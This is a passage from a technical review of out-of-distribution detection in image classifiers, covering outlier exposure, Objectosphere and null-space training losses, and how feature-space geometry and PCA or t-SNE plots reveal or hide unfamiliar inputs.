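The density-based model also bounds the confidence over a whole ball around a point, which tests on sampled images cannot do. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise for each of five datasets and computed the largest ball around each image in which their model's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times $1/K$. They then searched the same balls for inputs that other methods classify with high confidence. For the network trained with outlier exposure, the search found an input in every ball, on all five datasets, with confidence above the median for real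 test images. On CIFAR-10, this network's AUROC for separating real images from these inputs was 0%, compared with 98.8% for plain uniform noise. In ordinary use, the density-based model performed nearly as well as the other networks. Its test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, against 5.6% for the vanilla network, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 94.2%, against 95.3% for outlier exposure.

The guarantee depends on distance from the training images and weakens as an input approaches them, where $\hat p_{\text{in}}$ is large. It offers no protection against an adversarial example a short step from a real picture. The formula adds the same amount to every class, so it lowers the confidence inside the fooling regions without moving any decision boundary.

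### When detection is possible at all

All of these methods use outliers during training. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers algorithms that are given only samples from the training distribution. It proves that they cannot always learn to tell this distribution from an unseen source, even when the two never overlap. Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of non-overlapping distributions, and an OOD source can lie in the gaps between the samples, arbitrarily close to them.

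Detection becomes learnable if a known distance $\tau$ separates the two sources. The algorithm accepts every input within $\tau$ of some training sample, since no out-of-distribution input can be that close, and rejects the rest. With more samples, the accepted balls cover more of the training distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two cases. If the training distribution has a bounded diameter, a sufficient number of samples can be calculated in advance. Without such a bound, the algorithm still eventually stops with a good detector, but how long it will take can't be known beforehand. The number of balls of radius $\tau$ needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the region's dimension, so for images even the number calculated in advance may be far larger than any real dataset.

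The separation assumption is reasonable for far-OOD inputs such as noise, but much less reasonable for near-OOD ones. Adversarial examples break it by design. If an attacker changes a training image by less than $\tau$, this detector accepts the result, and the label then depends only on the classifier.

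## Pictures of feature space before and after outlier training

The proofs describe what every network of some family must do, or what ideal training would produce, but they do not show where inputs fall in the feature space of a particular trained network. Researchers often plot feature vectors as points to find out. Most networks have hundreds of features, so a plot has to flatten the feature space to two or three dimensions, which loses information. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, avoided this loss by using LeNet++, a small convolutional network whose last layer before the output has only two units, so a flat plot shows its whole feature space.

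### Ten digits in a plane

Dhamija and colleagues trained LeNet++ on the ten MNIST digits and then gave it handwritten characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. In the plot, each digit's features form a lobe pointing away from the origin. If the output layer adds no constants to the scores, every decision boundary is a straight line starting at the origin, so each class's region is a wedge of the plane. The Devanagari characters overlapped heavily with the lobes, and the network assigned most of them to a particular digit with high probability.

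A second network had a dustbin class (the paper calls it a background class) and was trained with handwritten Latin letters as outliers. Most of the Devanagari characters fell in the dustbin's region, although none were in the training data. Many of the rest lay near the origin, where probabilities are low, and overlapped with digits. Others lay far from the origin in the regions next to the dustbin, and the network confidently classified them as digits. Dhamija and colleagues see a general limitation in dustbin classes because they require the features of all unknown images to lie in one region, whichever known class an image resembles.

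### Why unfamiliar images have short feature vectors

In the plot of the vanilla network, unknown characters also tended to lie closer to the origin than digits. The average length of a feature vector was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for unknown images, with standard deviations of 27.5 and 18.5, so the two groups overlapped.

The length of the feature vector affects confidence much as scaling an input does, because doubling the vector doubles every score if the output layer has no constants. Without its constants, the toy network that classifies cats, dogs and trucks assigns scores of 2, 1 and −1 to the features (2, 1), with a confidence of 0.71. Shrinking the vector to a tenth of that length lowers the confidence to 0.38, close to the minimum of one third.

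The training loss may explain the difference in length. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, lengthening that image's feature vector lowers the loss further, so training keeps lengthening it. An unfamiliar image gets a long vector only if it activates the same units. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis*, which *COSTARR* (2025) quotes, that networks recognise unknown images by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than by detecting new ones.

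Some evidence supports the hypothesis. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports that, for a network trained on MNIST, noise was easier to detect as an outlier than Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters that share many features with digits. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) found that feature length alone separates known classes from unknown ones very well. Softmax discards part of this information because it depends only on differences between logits.

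*COSTARR* proposes an "attenuation hypothesis", which holds that unknown images often produce unusual activations, but in features to which the output layer gives little weight, so these activations barely change the scores. If that is right, a feature vector can contain evidence of novelty that doesn't show up in either the network's confidence or the vector's length.

In LeNet++, unknown images had shorter feature vectors, but the vectors were still long enough for confident mistakes. The vanilla network's output on unknown images had an average entropy of 0.318. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. Its maximum for ten classes is 2.303, and a 90–10 split between two classes gives 0.325.

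### Two losses that shorten them further

Dhamija and colleagues designed two losses to widen the gap in length. The *Entropic Open-Set loss*, $J_E$, is the outlier-exposure loss with a weight of one. It is lowest for an outlier when all classes get equal scores. Without constants in the output layer, the zero vector always gives equal scores, because every score is zero. In the toy network without constants, the origin is the only point where all three classes tie, and the same holds for ten classes in a plane unless the tips of their weight vectors lie on one line. The loss therefore pushes outliers towards the origin in LeNet++, whose feature space is a plane. In a feature space with more dimensions it does not have to, because many long vectors also give equal scores.

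The *Objectosphere loss* adds a term that acts on length directly:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max\left(\xi - \lVert h\rVert,\, 0\right)^2 & \text{for a known image,}\\ \lVert h\rVert^2 & \text{for a training outlier.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\xi$ is the minimum length set for the feature vectors of known images, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new term. With $\xi = 50$, a digit with a feature vector of length 30 adds a penalty of 400 before weighting, and one with length 60 adds none. An outlier with a feature vector of length 30 adds 900, and outliers avoid the penalty only at the zero vector. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the zero vector uniquely minimizes the loss for outliers if the output layer has no bias terms.

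Both losses shortened the features of unknown test images as intended:

| Training of LeNet++ | Mean length, digits | Mean length, unknown images | Mean entropy, unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 94.90 | 32.27 | 0.318 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 50.14 | 1.50 | 1.984 |
| Objectosphere | 76.80 | 2.19 | 2.031 |

A digit's feature vector was about three times as long as an unknown image's in the ordinary network, and more than thirty times as long in networks trained with either of the new losses.

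To measure detection, Dhamija and colleagues set a threshold on the probability of the winning class so that a fixed share of unknown images passes it. They then measured the percentage of known images that the network classifies correctly with a probability above the threshold. The next table gives these percentages when 1% of the unknown images pass. The CIFAR-10 rows come from a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features, trained with half of CIFAR-100's superclasses (groups of related classes) as outliers and tested on the other half and on SVHN. "Scaled" means that the researchers multiplied the Objectosphere network's probabilities by the feature length before applying the threshold. They report scaled results only where scaling helped.

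| Known classes | Unknown images | Vanilla | Dustbin class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari | 7.77 | 75.27 | 95.80 | 96.58 | – |
| MNIST | NotMNIST (printed letters) | 49.54 | 90.68 | 95.15 | 95.63 | – |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 92.88 | 97.26 | 98.04 | 97.85 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, unseen half | 23.39 | 34.29 | 35.01 | 35.95 | 43.34 |
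| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 45.99 | 48.03 | 42.77 | 50.74 | 54.54 |

The new losses clearly beat the dustbin class in the network with two features, but the differences are much smaller with 1,024 features, and on SVHN the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than no outlier training. This may be partly because the loss can meet its equal-probability target with long feature vectors, and the gains from scaling suggest that length matters in the larger network. Small differences between the Entropic Open-Set and Objectosphere losses mean little, because on LeNet++ the Entropic Open-Set loss equalled or beat Objectosphere with some random starting weights.

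The LeNet++ plots thus show the feature space exactly, but the network is unusual in having only two features. Ten classes and all outliers have to fit in a plane, which has much less room than the feature space of a network with hundreds of features. This makes crowding around the dustbin more likely and forces outliers with equal probabilities towards the origin.

### The augmented-CNN study

In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) extended the question to adversarial examples. They suspect that over-generalization causes errors on both adversarial and OOD inputs, because an attacker can look for the arbitrary decisions a network makes where it has no training data. If so, a network that learns to reject unrelated pictures should also reject some adversarial examples, even if it saw none during training.

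They tested this on two pairs of datasets. For MNIST, the outliers were letters from NotMNIST, which contains 18,724 images of the letters A to J in many typefaces. They used 10,000 of these images to train the dustbin class and the rest as test outliers. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from CIFAR-100, excluding the five superclasses that resemble CIFAR-10's classes: two groups of vehicles, small mammals, medium-sized mammals and large carnivores. They used 30,000 of the remaining images to train the dustbin class.

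The MNIST network was small, with three convolution layers and one fully connected layer, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The CIFAR-10 network was VGG-16, an older standard design with thirteen convolution layers and three fully connected layers. Abbasi and Gagné trained each design both with and without a dustbin class.

The adversarial examples were computed on separate networks, so these were black-box attacks. The two attacks were the fast gradient sign method and its targeted version, which changes the image to lower the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

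The researchers then plotted the features of clean images, outliers and adversarial examples in three dimensions, using *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA subtracts the average feature vector $\bar h$ and finds the direction $u_1$ along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction $u_2$ of greatest variation perpendicular to $u_1$, and so on. Each image's position in the plot is given by its first three coordinates,

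$$a_i = u_i \cdot (h - \bar h), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3 ,$$

and the plot omits the remaining directions. In a companion paper, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs) with Out-distribution Learning*, give the dimension of the CIFAR feature space as 512, so the CIFAR-10 plots would leave out 509 directions.

In the plots of the vanilla networks, outliers and adversarial examples lie among or right next to the clean images. In the plots of the augmented networks, the outliers form a separate group, and many adversarial examples lie in or near it. Others stay close to the clean images of their true class, and the network classifies some of these correctly. The separation is clearer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where the augmented network rejected only about 30% of the fast-gradient-sign images.

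Abbasi and Gagné support the plots with measurements on the test outliers. The vanilla networks assigned these images to a known class with an average confidence of about 86% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. The augmented networks rejected 99.96% and 95.36% of them, respectively. Average confidence and the share of images rejected are different measures, so the two pairs of numbers are not directly comparable. The test outliers came from the same datasets as the training outliers, so the high rejection rates do not show how the networks would treat a new kind of outlier.

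Abbasi later plotted the features of a control network, a VGG-16 whose dustbin class she trained on SVHN house numbers instead of CIFAR-100 images. In these plots, CIFAR-100 images and adversarial examples stay mixed with the CIFAR-10 classes, much as they do in a vanilla network. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, a network trained this way rejected 99.94% of SVHN images, but only 3.82% of CIFAR-100 images and no fast-gradient-sign images.

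A dustbin class alone therefore does not separate unfamiliar inputs from the known classes. The control also limits the hypothesis that the two kinds of error have a common cause. Outlier training on house numbers reduced over-generalization in one part of input space but did not move the adversarial examples. The errors therefore share a cause at most in the parts of input space that a particular set of outliers affects.

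### What the loss already guarantees

Abbasi and colleagues describe the separate group as a new "sub-manifold" in a more expressive feature space, and say the augmented network maps many kinds of unfamiliar input onto it. Part of this separation follows from the dustbin loss. To reject a training outlier, the network must place its features in the dustbin's flat-sided region, and the loss is lower when they lie far beyond the boundary. A network that rejects 99.96% of the NotMNIST letters must have put that share of them in this region, so a plot of their features adds little information beyond the rejection rate.

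The adversarial examples are more interesting, because the network had no training target for them. But their rejection rate already gives the share that lies on the dustbin's side of the boundary. A plot could also show whether the rejected images form a cluster with a clear gap around it or lie just across the boundary, but three components out of 512 are a weak basis for judging that.

The argument applies only to the layer just before the output, and the papers describe the plotted layer differently. Abbasi and Gagné call it the last convolution layer, Abbasi calls it the penultimate layer, and Abbasi and colleagues use both names for similar plots. In the MNIST network both names fit the same activations, because only one fully connected layer follows the convolutions, but in VGG-16 they refer to different layers. If the CIFAR-10 plots show the last convolution layer, the separation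 in them is somewhat more informative, because the output loss does not require separation at a layer that has further hidden layers after it.

### What three components can hide or exaggerate

PCA selects the directions along which the points vary most, whether or not those directions separate the groups of interest. Suppose that known images and outliers both vary with standard deviations of 10, 7 and 5 along three directions, and that the outliers are shifted by 1 along a fourth direction in which each group has a standard deviation of only 0.1. PCA leaves out the fourth direction, so the two groups look completely mixed in the plot. Yet a flat boundary halfway between them would lie five standard deviations from each group's mean and separate them almost without error.

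The plots of the vanilla networks could be misleading in this way. A vanilla network learns features that distinguish its own classes, so the directions of greatest variation mostly reflect differences between those classes. Separating ten classes can easily require more than three directions. Any direction that distinguishes outliers from known images may account for much less of the variation.

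A gap in a PCA plot is more trustworthy. Each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the features, so if a plane separates two groups of points in the plot, a hyperplane separates them in the full feature space. But a plot with few points can show a gap that more images would fill.

PCA can exaggerate the gap between groups relative to the spread within them. Suppose the centres of the known images and the outliers lie 5 apart along one direction, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of 512 directions. The plot shows two tight clusters ten standard deviations apart. In the full space, two points from the same group are typically 16 apart, and two points from different groups 16.8 apart. A linear classifier can separate the groups perfectly, even though a known image is typically almost as far from other known images as it is from outliers.

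The axes also differ from plot to plot. Training an augmented network moves the outliers far in the dustbin's direction, and if the PCA includes the outliers, that direction can become one of the three axes. The plots before and after outlier training therefore show different directions of different feature spaces, and PCA is more likely to pick up the outliers' direction after training than before it.

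### t-SNE and UMAP

Abbasi also plotted the CIFAR-10 features with t-SNE, a popular method that can bend and stretch the feature space to fit a plane. For each point $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to the other points into probabilities,

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{m\neq i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_m\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}} ,$$

and then arranges points in the plane so that a similar formula with slower decay gives similar probabilities. It chooses the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the *perplexity*, which Abbasi set to 20. A point in a sparse region gets a larger width than one in a dense region, so the plot does not preserve differences in density.

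*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that you cannot tell from a t-SNE plot how strong clusters are or how extreme outliers are. One reason is that adding the same constant to all the squared distances leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels in the formula. For example, distances of 1 within groups and 5.1 between them have squares of 1 and 26. Adding 255 to both squares gives distances of 16 and 16.8, but the t-SNE plot is the same. The paper also found cases in which a plot does not even reveal whether clusters or outliers exist. It acknowledges that ignoring a constant can be useful, because high-dimensional noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

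Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) prove in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that an early phase of t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original space. So a t-SNE plot that mixes outliers with known classes is some evidence that the outliers do not form a well-separated cluster. The outliers may still be far from the known classes, though, because outliers scattered far from the classes and from each other may also appear among the other points in the plot.

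UMAP is a newer alternative to t-SNE. It builds a network of nearest neighbours and measures distances from each point relative to how far away its nearest neighbours are, so it also discards the overall scale. The theorems about t-SNE do not necessarily apply to UMAP, which *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* lists among the methods that researchers do not yet fully understand.

### Checking the pictures in the full feature space

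A linear probe can test whether a network's features separate outliers from known images across all 512 dimensions. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the feature vectors to tell the two groups apart, while the network itself stays fixed. It needs separate test images, because in 512 dimensions a hyperplane can perfectly separate almost any two groups with 513 points in total, even if the labels are random. If a probe on the vanilla network's features had an AUROC near 50% on new images, there would be no useful linear separation, and the mixing in the plot would be accurate to that extent. A high AUROC would mean that the groups differ in a way the plot doesn't show.

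Because a probe is trained on examples of outliers, which a vanilla network in use doesn't have, a second test should use a score based only on known images, such as the distance to the nearest training features. Running both tests on the vanilla and augmented networks, with outliers from datasets not used to train the networks or the probe, would show how much outlier training changes the features themselves. For adversarial examples, the comparison should also include clean images with random changes of the same size. If the augmented network rejected these images as often as the adversarial ones, the plots would show a response to noise rather than to the attack.

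Some of Abbasi's own measurements suggest that the PCA plots of the vanilla network hide much of the separation between outliers and CIFAR-10 images. The features of new CIFAR-10 images lay an average of 1.03 from the nearest CIFAR-10 training features, while the averages for six sets of outliers ranged from 2.23 to 2.95. Groups with averages this far apart can still overlap, but the difference does not fit the impression the plots give that the outliers are simply mixed in with the CIFAR-10 images.

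Abbasi also compared the augmented network with detectors that use a vanilla one. A threshold on the vanilla network's confidence rejected 44.81% of outliers on average, but also 7.01% of CIFAR-10 test images. A detector based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the training features vary in that direction, rejected 80.68% of outliers and 5.90% of test images. This distance gives full weight to the low-variation directions that PCA drops. The augmented network did only slightly better than the Mahalanobis detector, rejecting 85.10% of outliers and 5.65% of test images.

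The comparison does not isolate the effect of the plotted features, because Abbasi tuned the Mahalanobis detector's threshold on samples from each outlier set, an advantage the augmented network did not have, and because such detectors can also use earlier layers. Still, the vanilla network already contained much of the information needed to reject the outliers, although neither its confidence nor a three-dimensional plot showed it.

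## Where out-of-distribution inputs lie when feature space is measured

Lengths, angles and distances can be measured across all 512 dimensions of a feature space, while a plot shows only two or three. These measurements are fairly consistent about where a vanilla network places unfamiliar images, but less consistent about how outlier training changes that placement. One reported result is hard to reconcile with the rest.

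### Length, angle, share and distance

Researchers mostly measure four things about a feature vector $h$:

- Its *length* is $\lVert h\rVert$. Some researchers first subtract the global mean $\mu_G$, the average of the class means, and the result is the *centred* length.
- Its *cosine* with a class mean $\mu_c$ is $h\cdot\mu_c/(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert)$. This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The largest cosine over all classes describes how directly the features point towards the nearest class.
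- Its *share inside the classes' subspace* is the fraction of its squared length that lies in the span of the output layer's weight vectors.
- Its *neighbour distance* is the distance from $h$ to the nearest training feature, or to the $k$-th nearest.

Suppose we add a third feature to the toy network of cats, dogs and trucks, and the output layer gives it zero weight for every class. The cat class has a mean of (2, 1, 0), one training image has exactly those features, and an unfamiliar image has the features (2, 1, 5). The unfamiliar image's feature vector has a length of 5.48, compared with 2.24 for the cat's. Its cosine with the cat mean is 0.41, only 17% of its squared length lies inside the classes' subspace, and its distance to the training image is 5. Yet both images have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the network classifies both as cats with a probability of 0.665.

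### Neural collapse and the null space

The third direction in this example is the *null space* of the output layer, the set of vectors $v$ with $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to $h$ does not change any score. With ten classes and 512 features, the null space has at least 502 dimensions.

The features of known images tend to leave most of these dimensions unused. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears when training continues long after the network has learned to classify its training images. The features of each class converge towards their mean. The centred class means become equal in length and equally spaced in angle, and each class's weight vector lines up with its centred mean. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centred means is $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is 120° for three classes and 96.4° for ten. The centred means add up to zero,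 so ten of them span only nine dimensions.

Real networks only approximate this pattern. Abrahao suggests that weaker collapse may explain the poorer detection results with 200 classes and 512 features, but does not measure the collapse there.

### What each kind of score can detect

Detectors based on class outputs, such as those that use the highest probability or the *energy* score $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, depend on $h$ only through $Wh$. No such detector can tell apart the two images in the toy example, which both have an energy of 2.41. The neighbour distance separates them because it counts every direction equally.

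Neighbour distance has the opposite weakness because it doesn't depend on which directions matter for the classes. At (1, 1, 0) all three classes tie at a probability of one third, so a detector based on class outputs would flag an image there. But if the cats' features spread widely, some training cats may lie close to that point, and the neighbour distance would then be typical.

Abrahao states a stronger form of this trade-off for an idealised, fully collapsed network. In that network, scores that use only the direction of the class outputs do no better than chance on near-OOD images, scores that use only their length do no better than chance on far-OOD images, and no standard score detects both. The trained vanilla ResNet-18 in the same preprint does not behave like this. Its neighbour distance has an AUROC of 90.64% on near-OOD images and 91.02% on far-OOD images, and using its highest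 class probability as the score gives 88.03% and 90.57%.

### Unfamiliar images in a vanilla network

Abrahao's main measurements come from a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10. The auxiliary outliers are photographs from TIN-597, a set built from ImageNet classes for outlier training. This network never trained on them, so the table below shows where an ordinary network maps outliers in feature space, not the effect of outlier training.

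| Source | Relative length | Largest cosine | Share inside | Length outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| Auxiliary outliers | 0.833 | 0.714 | 0.952 | 1.27 |
| Near-OOD test images | 0.836 | 0.719 | 0.953 | 1.24 |
| Far-OOD test images | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.949 | 1.37 |

Lengths are measured after centring, and relative length is length divided by the average for training images. Judging by the other columns, the share here seems to be a fraction of length rather than squared length, and the subspace seems to be the one the known images occupy.

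Even far-OOD images keep about 95% of their centred length inside the subspace of the known classes, so little of it lies in unused dimensions. They differ from near-OOD images mainly in being shorter, and from training images mainly in direction. A cosine of 0.958 corresponds to an angle of 17° from the class mean, and one of 0.719 to 44°. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, a point halfway between two class means has a cosine of 0.67 with each. An average of 0.72 is therefore roughly what we would see if most near-OOD images fell between two classes, slightly closer to one, but a mixture of images very close to a class mean and images far from every class mean could give the same average.

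These numbers depend heavily on centring. Without it, the average length was 6.25 for known images and 5.93 for near-OOD images, a difference of only 5%. The share of squared length inside the span of the output weights was 72.2% for known images and 65.3% for near-OOD images. Centring probably matters because a ResNet-18's features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so all images share a large common component. This component lengthens the vectors of known and unfamiliar images alike, and much of it can lie in the null space.

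Abrahao calls the auxiliary outliers "geometrically indistinguishable" from real near-OOD data. Their four averages nearly coincide, but two groups of points in 512 dimensions can share those averages and still lie in different places. The two groups also partly share a source. The OpenOOD benchmark takes its near-OOD test images for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. TIN-597 excludes the classes of Tiny ImageNet, but both sets consist of ImageNet photographs.

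Tests on networks trained on CIFAR-100 show how much such an overlap can matter. After outlier exposure with TIN-597, the AUROC was 99.92% on Tiny ImageNet but 77.38% on CIFAR-10 photographs, slightly below the vanilla network's 77.56%. With Places365 scene photographs as the outliers, the AUROC was 95.20% on Tiny ImageNet and 75.05% on CIFAR-10. Abrahao, who reports these results, warns that the overlap inflates outlier exposure's score. The geometric table has only one row for near-OOD images, so we cannot tell whether the outliers match CIFAR-100 photographs as closely as Tiny ImageNet ones. The match supports Abrahao's view that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundary around the known classes, but a separate test of outlier subsets is better evidence.

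### Why unfamiliar features shrink

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tracked the shrinking layer by layer in two networks. They gave an MNIST network increasingly rotated digits and a CIFAR-10 network increasingly noisy photographs. At each layer they measured the length of $W_i\phi_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the vector that enters the layer and $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, this length fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more with each successive layer.

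They also measured how much of $\phi_i$ lay in the few directions that the layer's weights amplify most. This share fell too, which suggests a mechanism. Training tunes each layer to the directions in which the representations of training images mostly lie. A smaller share of an unfamiliar image's representation lies in those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. If the signal vanishes, only the constants that the layers add are left, and the output is the same for every input. Kang and colleagues tested this by setting the representation near the end of a network to zero. The output came close to the *optimal constant solution*, the constant prediction with the lowest average training loss. For ten equally common classes, that is a probability of 10% each.

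The tendency held across eight datasets, in convolutional networks and a language model, but most of the shifted inputs, such as a rotated 6 or a sketch of a dog, still belonged to known classes. Abrahao's table and the LeNet++ measurements of Dhamija and colleagues extend the finding to images of other classes. The difference in length was large in LeNet++ and modest in ResNet-18.

Out-of-distribution inputs do not always shorten the features. In a network that predicts age from photographs of faces, blur shortened the features, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lengthened them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it also predicted higher ages for noisier faces. Adversarial examples can also break this pattern. Feature length depends on the architecture too, since many transformers normalise the feature vector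 just before the output layer, which makes its length there nearly the same for all images.

### Shrinking features and rising confidence

The shrinking is found by comparing familiar and unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size, so it does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost every ray. The theorem concerns a single input as it grows without limit.

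In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies the features and scores by $\alpha$. Suppose a two-class network of this kind gives a familiar input a score gap of 5, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.993. An unfamiliar input of the same length has shorter features, a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.731. If we multiply the unfamiliar input by 10, its gap becomes 10 and its confidence rises to 0.99995. The network responds weakly to inputs in that direction, but any nonzero gap grows in proportion to the input, so a large enough input still gets high confidence.

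Kang and colleagues prove a version of the shrinking for inputs of length at most 1, a limit that rules out this kind of growth. Their theorem covers deep, wide ReLU networks with two classes, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent. Training drives the weight matrix of every layer towards responding to almost only one direction. If the representations of unfamiliar inputs have only a small component in that direction at even one layer, the final output is small. The researchers do not prove that the representations meet this condition, but hypothesise that they do because training never adapts the network to unfamiliar inputs.

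Pixel values are also bounded, so shrinking is often the better assumption for photographs. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on brightened noise even after clipping the pixels to the valid range, so low confidence isn't guaranteed.

### Where outlier exposure moves the features

*Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of the features after plain outlier exposure, which Abrahao does not. Its CIFAR experiments used a random sample of 300,000 small photographs as outliers, and measured the features of known test images and of outliers from other datasets. The table gives the average distances between these features and the class means, and their average cosines with the class means. The last row describes the paper's own method, which adds a loss that pushes outliers into the null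 space.

| Training | Distance, known | Distance, OOD | Cosine, known | Cosine, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 2.31 | 3.08 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Outlier exposure | 1.46 | 4.91 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Null-space training | 1.47 | 6.18 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Outlier exposure sets a target only for the output probabilities, but it also changes the features a great deal. The features of known images moved closer to their class means, while those of unfamiliar images moved away from the class means and changed direction. A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36°, and a cosine of 0.49 to 61°.

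Wu and colleagues also measured how much of each feature vector lies outside the span of the output weights. The difference between OOD and known images was 0.13 in the vanilla network, 0.42 after outlier exposure and 0.43 after null-space training. By this measure, outlier exposure alone moved OOD images out of the classes' subspace almost as far as null-space training, which was designed to do so. In the researchers' plot of SVHN features, however, the outliers of the outlier-exposed network seem to stay in nearly the same subspace as the known images. The measurement deserves more weight because the plot shows only two known classes and one extra direction.

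### Training outliers into the null space

Outlier exposure reaches its lowest loss wherever all the scores tie. The null space is such a place if the output layer's constants are equal, and so is the origin. Wu and colleagues chose the null space because it has so much unused room. For an outlier with features $h$, they add the loss

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{h\cdot w_k}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w_k\rVert}\right| ,$$

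the average absolute cosine with the weight vectors. In the toy network with three features, it is 0.55 at (2, 1, 0), 0.23 at (2, 1, 5) and 0 at (0, 0, 5). For known images, a second term rewards a high cosine with the correct class's weight vector. The method keeps the ordinary outlier-exposure loss and adds both new terms to it. At test time, its detection score is the highest probability plus the average absolute cosine.

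With the threshold set to accept 95% of known CIFAR-100 images, networks accepted 37.77% of OOD images after outlier exposure and 29.47% after null-space training. On CIFAR-10, where networks accepted only 3.36% of OOD images after outlier exposure, null-space training reduced the share to 2.49%, but AUROC also fell slightly, from 99.02% to 98.93%.

Two further experiments suggest that the unused dimensions matter. When Wu and colleagues replaced the cosine with a loss that increases the plain distance between outliers and the weight vectors, the accepted share on CIFAR-100 rose to 43.20%, worse than with outlier exposure alone. They also tried a smaller network with 64 features for the 100 classes, where the weight vectors will generally span all 64 dimensions and leave no null space. The method hardly helped this network. The accepted share fell only from 46.41% to 44.26%, and AUROC rose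 from 89.04% to 89.09%.

### A neighbour score below chance

Abrahao reimplemented null-space training with ResNet-18 and TIN-597 and reports that it severely impaired OOD detection by neighbour distance. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, neighbour distance had an AUROC of 14.38%, far worse than guessing, while the highest probability had an AUROC of 93.75%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.84% and 87.86%.

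The proposed explanation is a theorem about distances. Suppose that every known feature $h_{\text{in}}$ lies in the span of the output weights and every outlier feature $h_{\text{out}}$ in the null space. The two are then perpendicular, so the middle term of the squared distance vanishes:

$$\lVert h_{\text{in}} - h_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 - 2\,h_{\text{in}}\cdot h_{\text{out}} + \lVert h_{\text{out}}\rVert^2 = r_{\text{in}}^2 + r_{\text{out}}^2 .$$

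Every outlier of length $r_{\text{out}}$ is therefore at the same distance, $\sqrt{r_{\text{in}}^2 + r_{\text{out}}^2}$, from every known feature of length $r_{\text{in}}$, whatever its class. In the reimplemented network, $r_{\text{in}}$ averaged 4.51 and $r_{\text{out}}$ averaged 3.55, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{20.3 + 12.6} = 5.74$.

The derivation is correct, but it does not explain the failure. A neighbour detector has to distinguish outliers from known test images by their distance to the nearest training image. If that distance is always 5.74 for outliers and usually about 1 for known images, the detector makes almost no mistakes. A constant outlier distance does harm only if known images lie just as far from one another. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome depends on how tightly the known features cluster, but does not report their neighbour distances.

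The features that Abrahao measured only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. After null-space training, 7.3% of the outliers' squared length remained in the span of the weights, close to the ideal of zero. For known images the share was 60.7%, whereas the theorem requires 100%. The remaining 39.3% corresponds to a null-space component of length 2.83. If that component differed greatly between known images, two images of the same class could lie about 4 apart. An outlier whose null-space component matched that of a training image could lie as close as 2.6 to that image. Known images could then have larger neighbour distances than outliers, and the score would rank them as less familiar.

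Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite, with known images 1.47 from their class means and OOD images 6.18. However, they used a different network and different outliers, and they did not test neighbour distance on the retrained network. Reversing the score would change the AUROC from 14.38% to 85.62%, so neighbour distance still carried a good deal of information. Either the geometry just described or an accidental change of sign in the code would produce such a result. Histograms of the neighbour distances for known and OOD images would show which explanation is correct. Until someone publishes them, the result is weak evidence that null-space training ruins distance-based detection in general.

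The same measurements do explain why class outputs worked so well. In the vanilla network, the part of an outlier's feature vector that the output layer can respond to was 90% as long as a known image's. After null-space training, it was only 27% as long.

### A length target that depends on the angle

GEODE is also the name of the training method that Abrahao proposes. It uses no outlier images. It makes synthetic outliers by shuffling each feature separately across a batch of known images, so that the vectors (2, 1) and (0, 3) might become (2, 3) and (0, 1). The loss then pulls the length of each synthetic vector towards a target:

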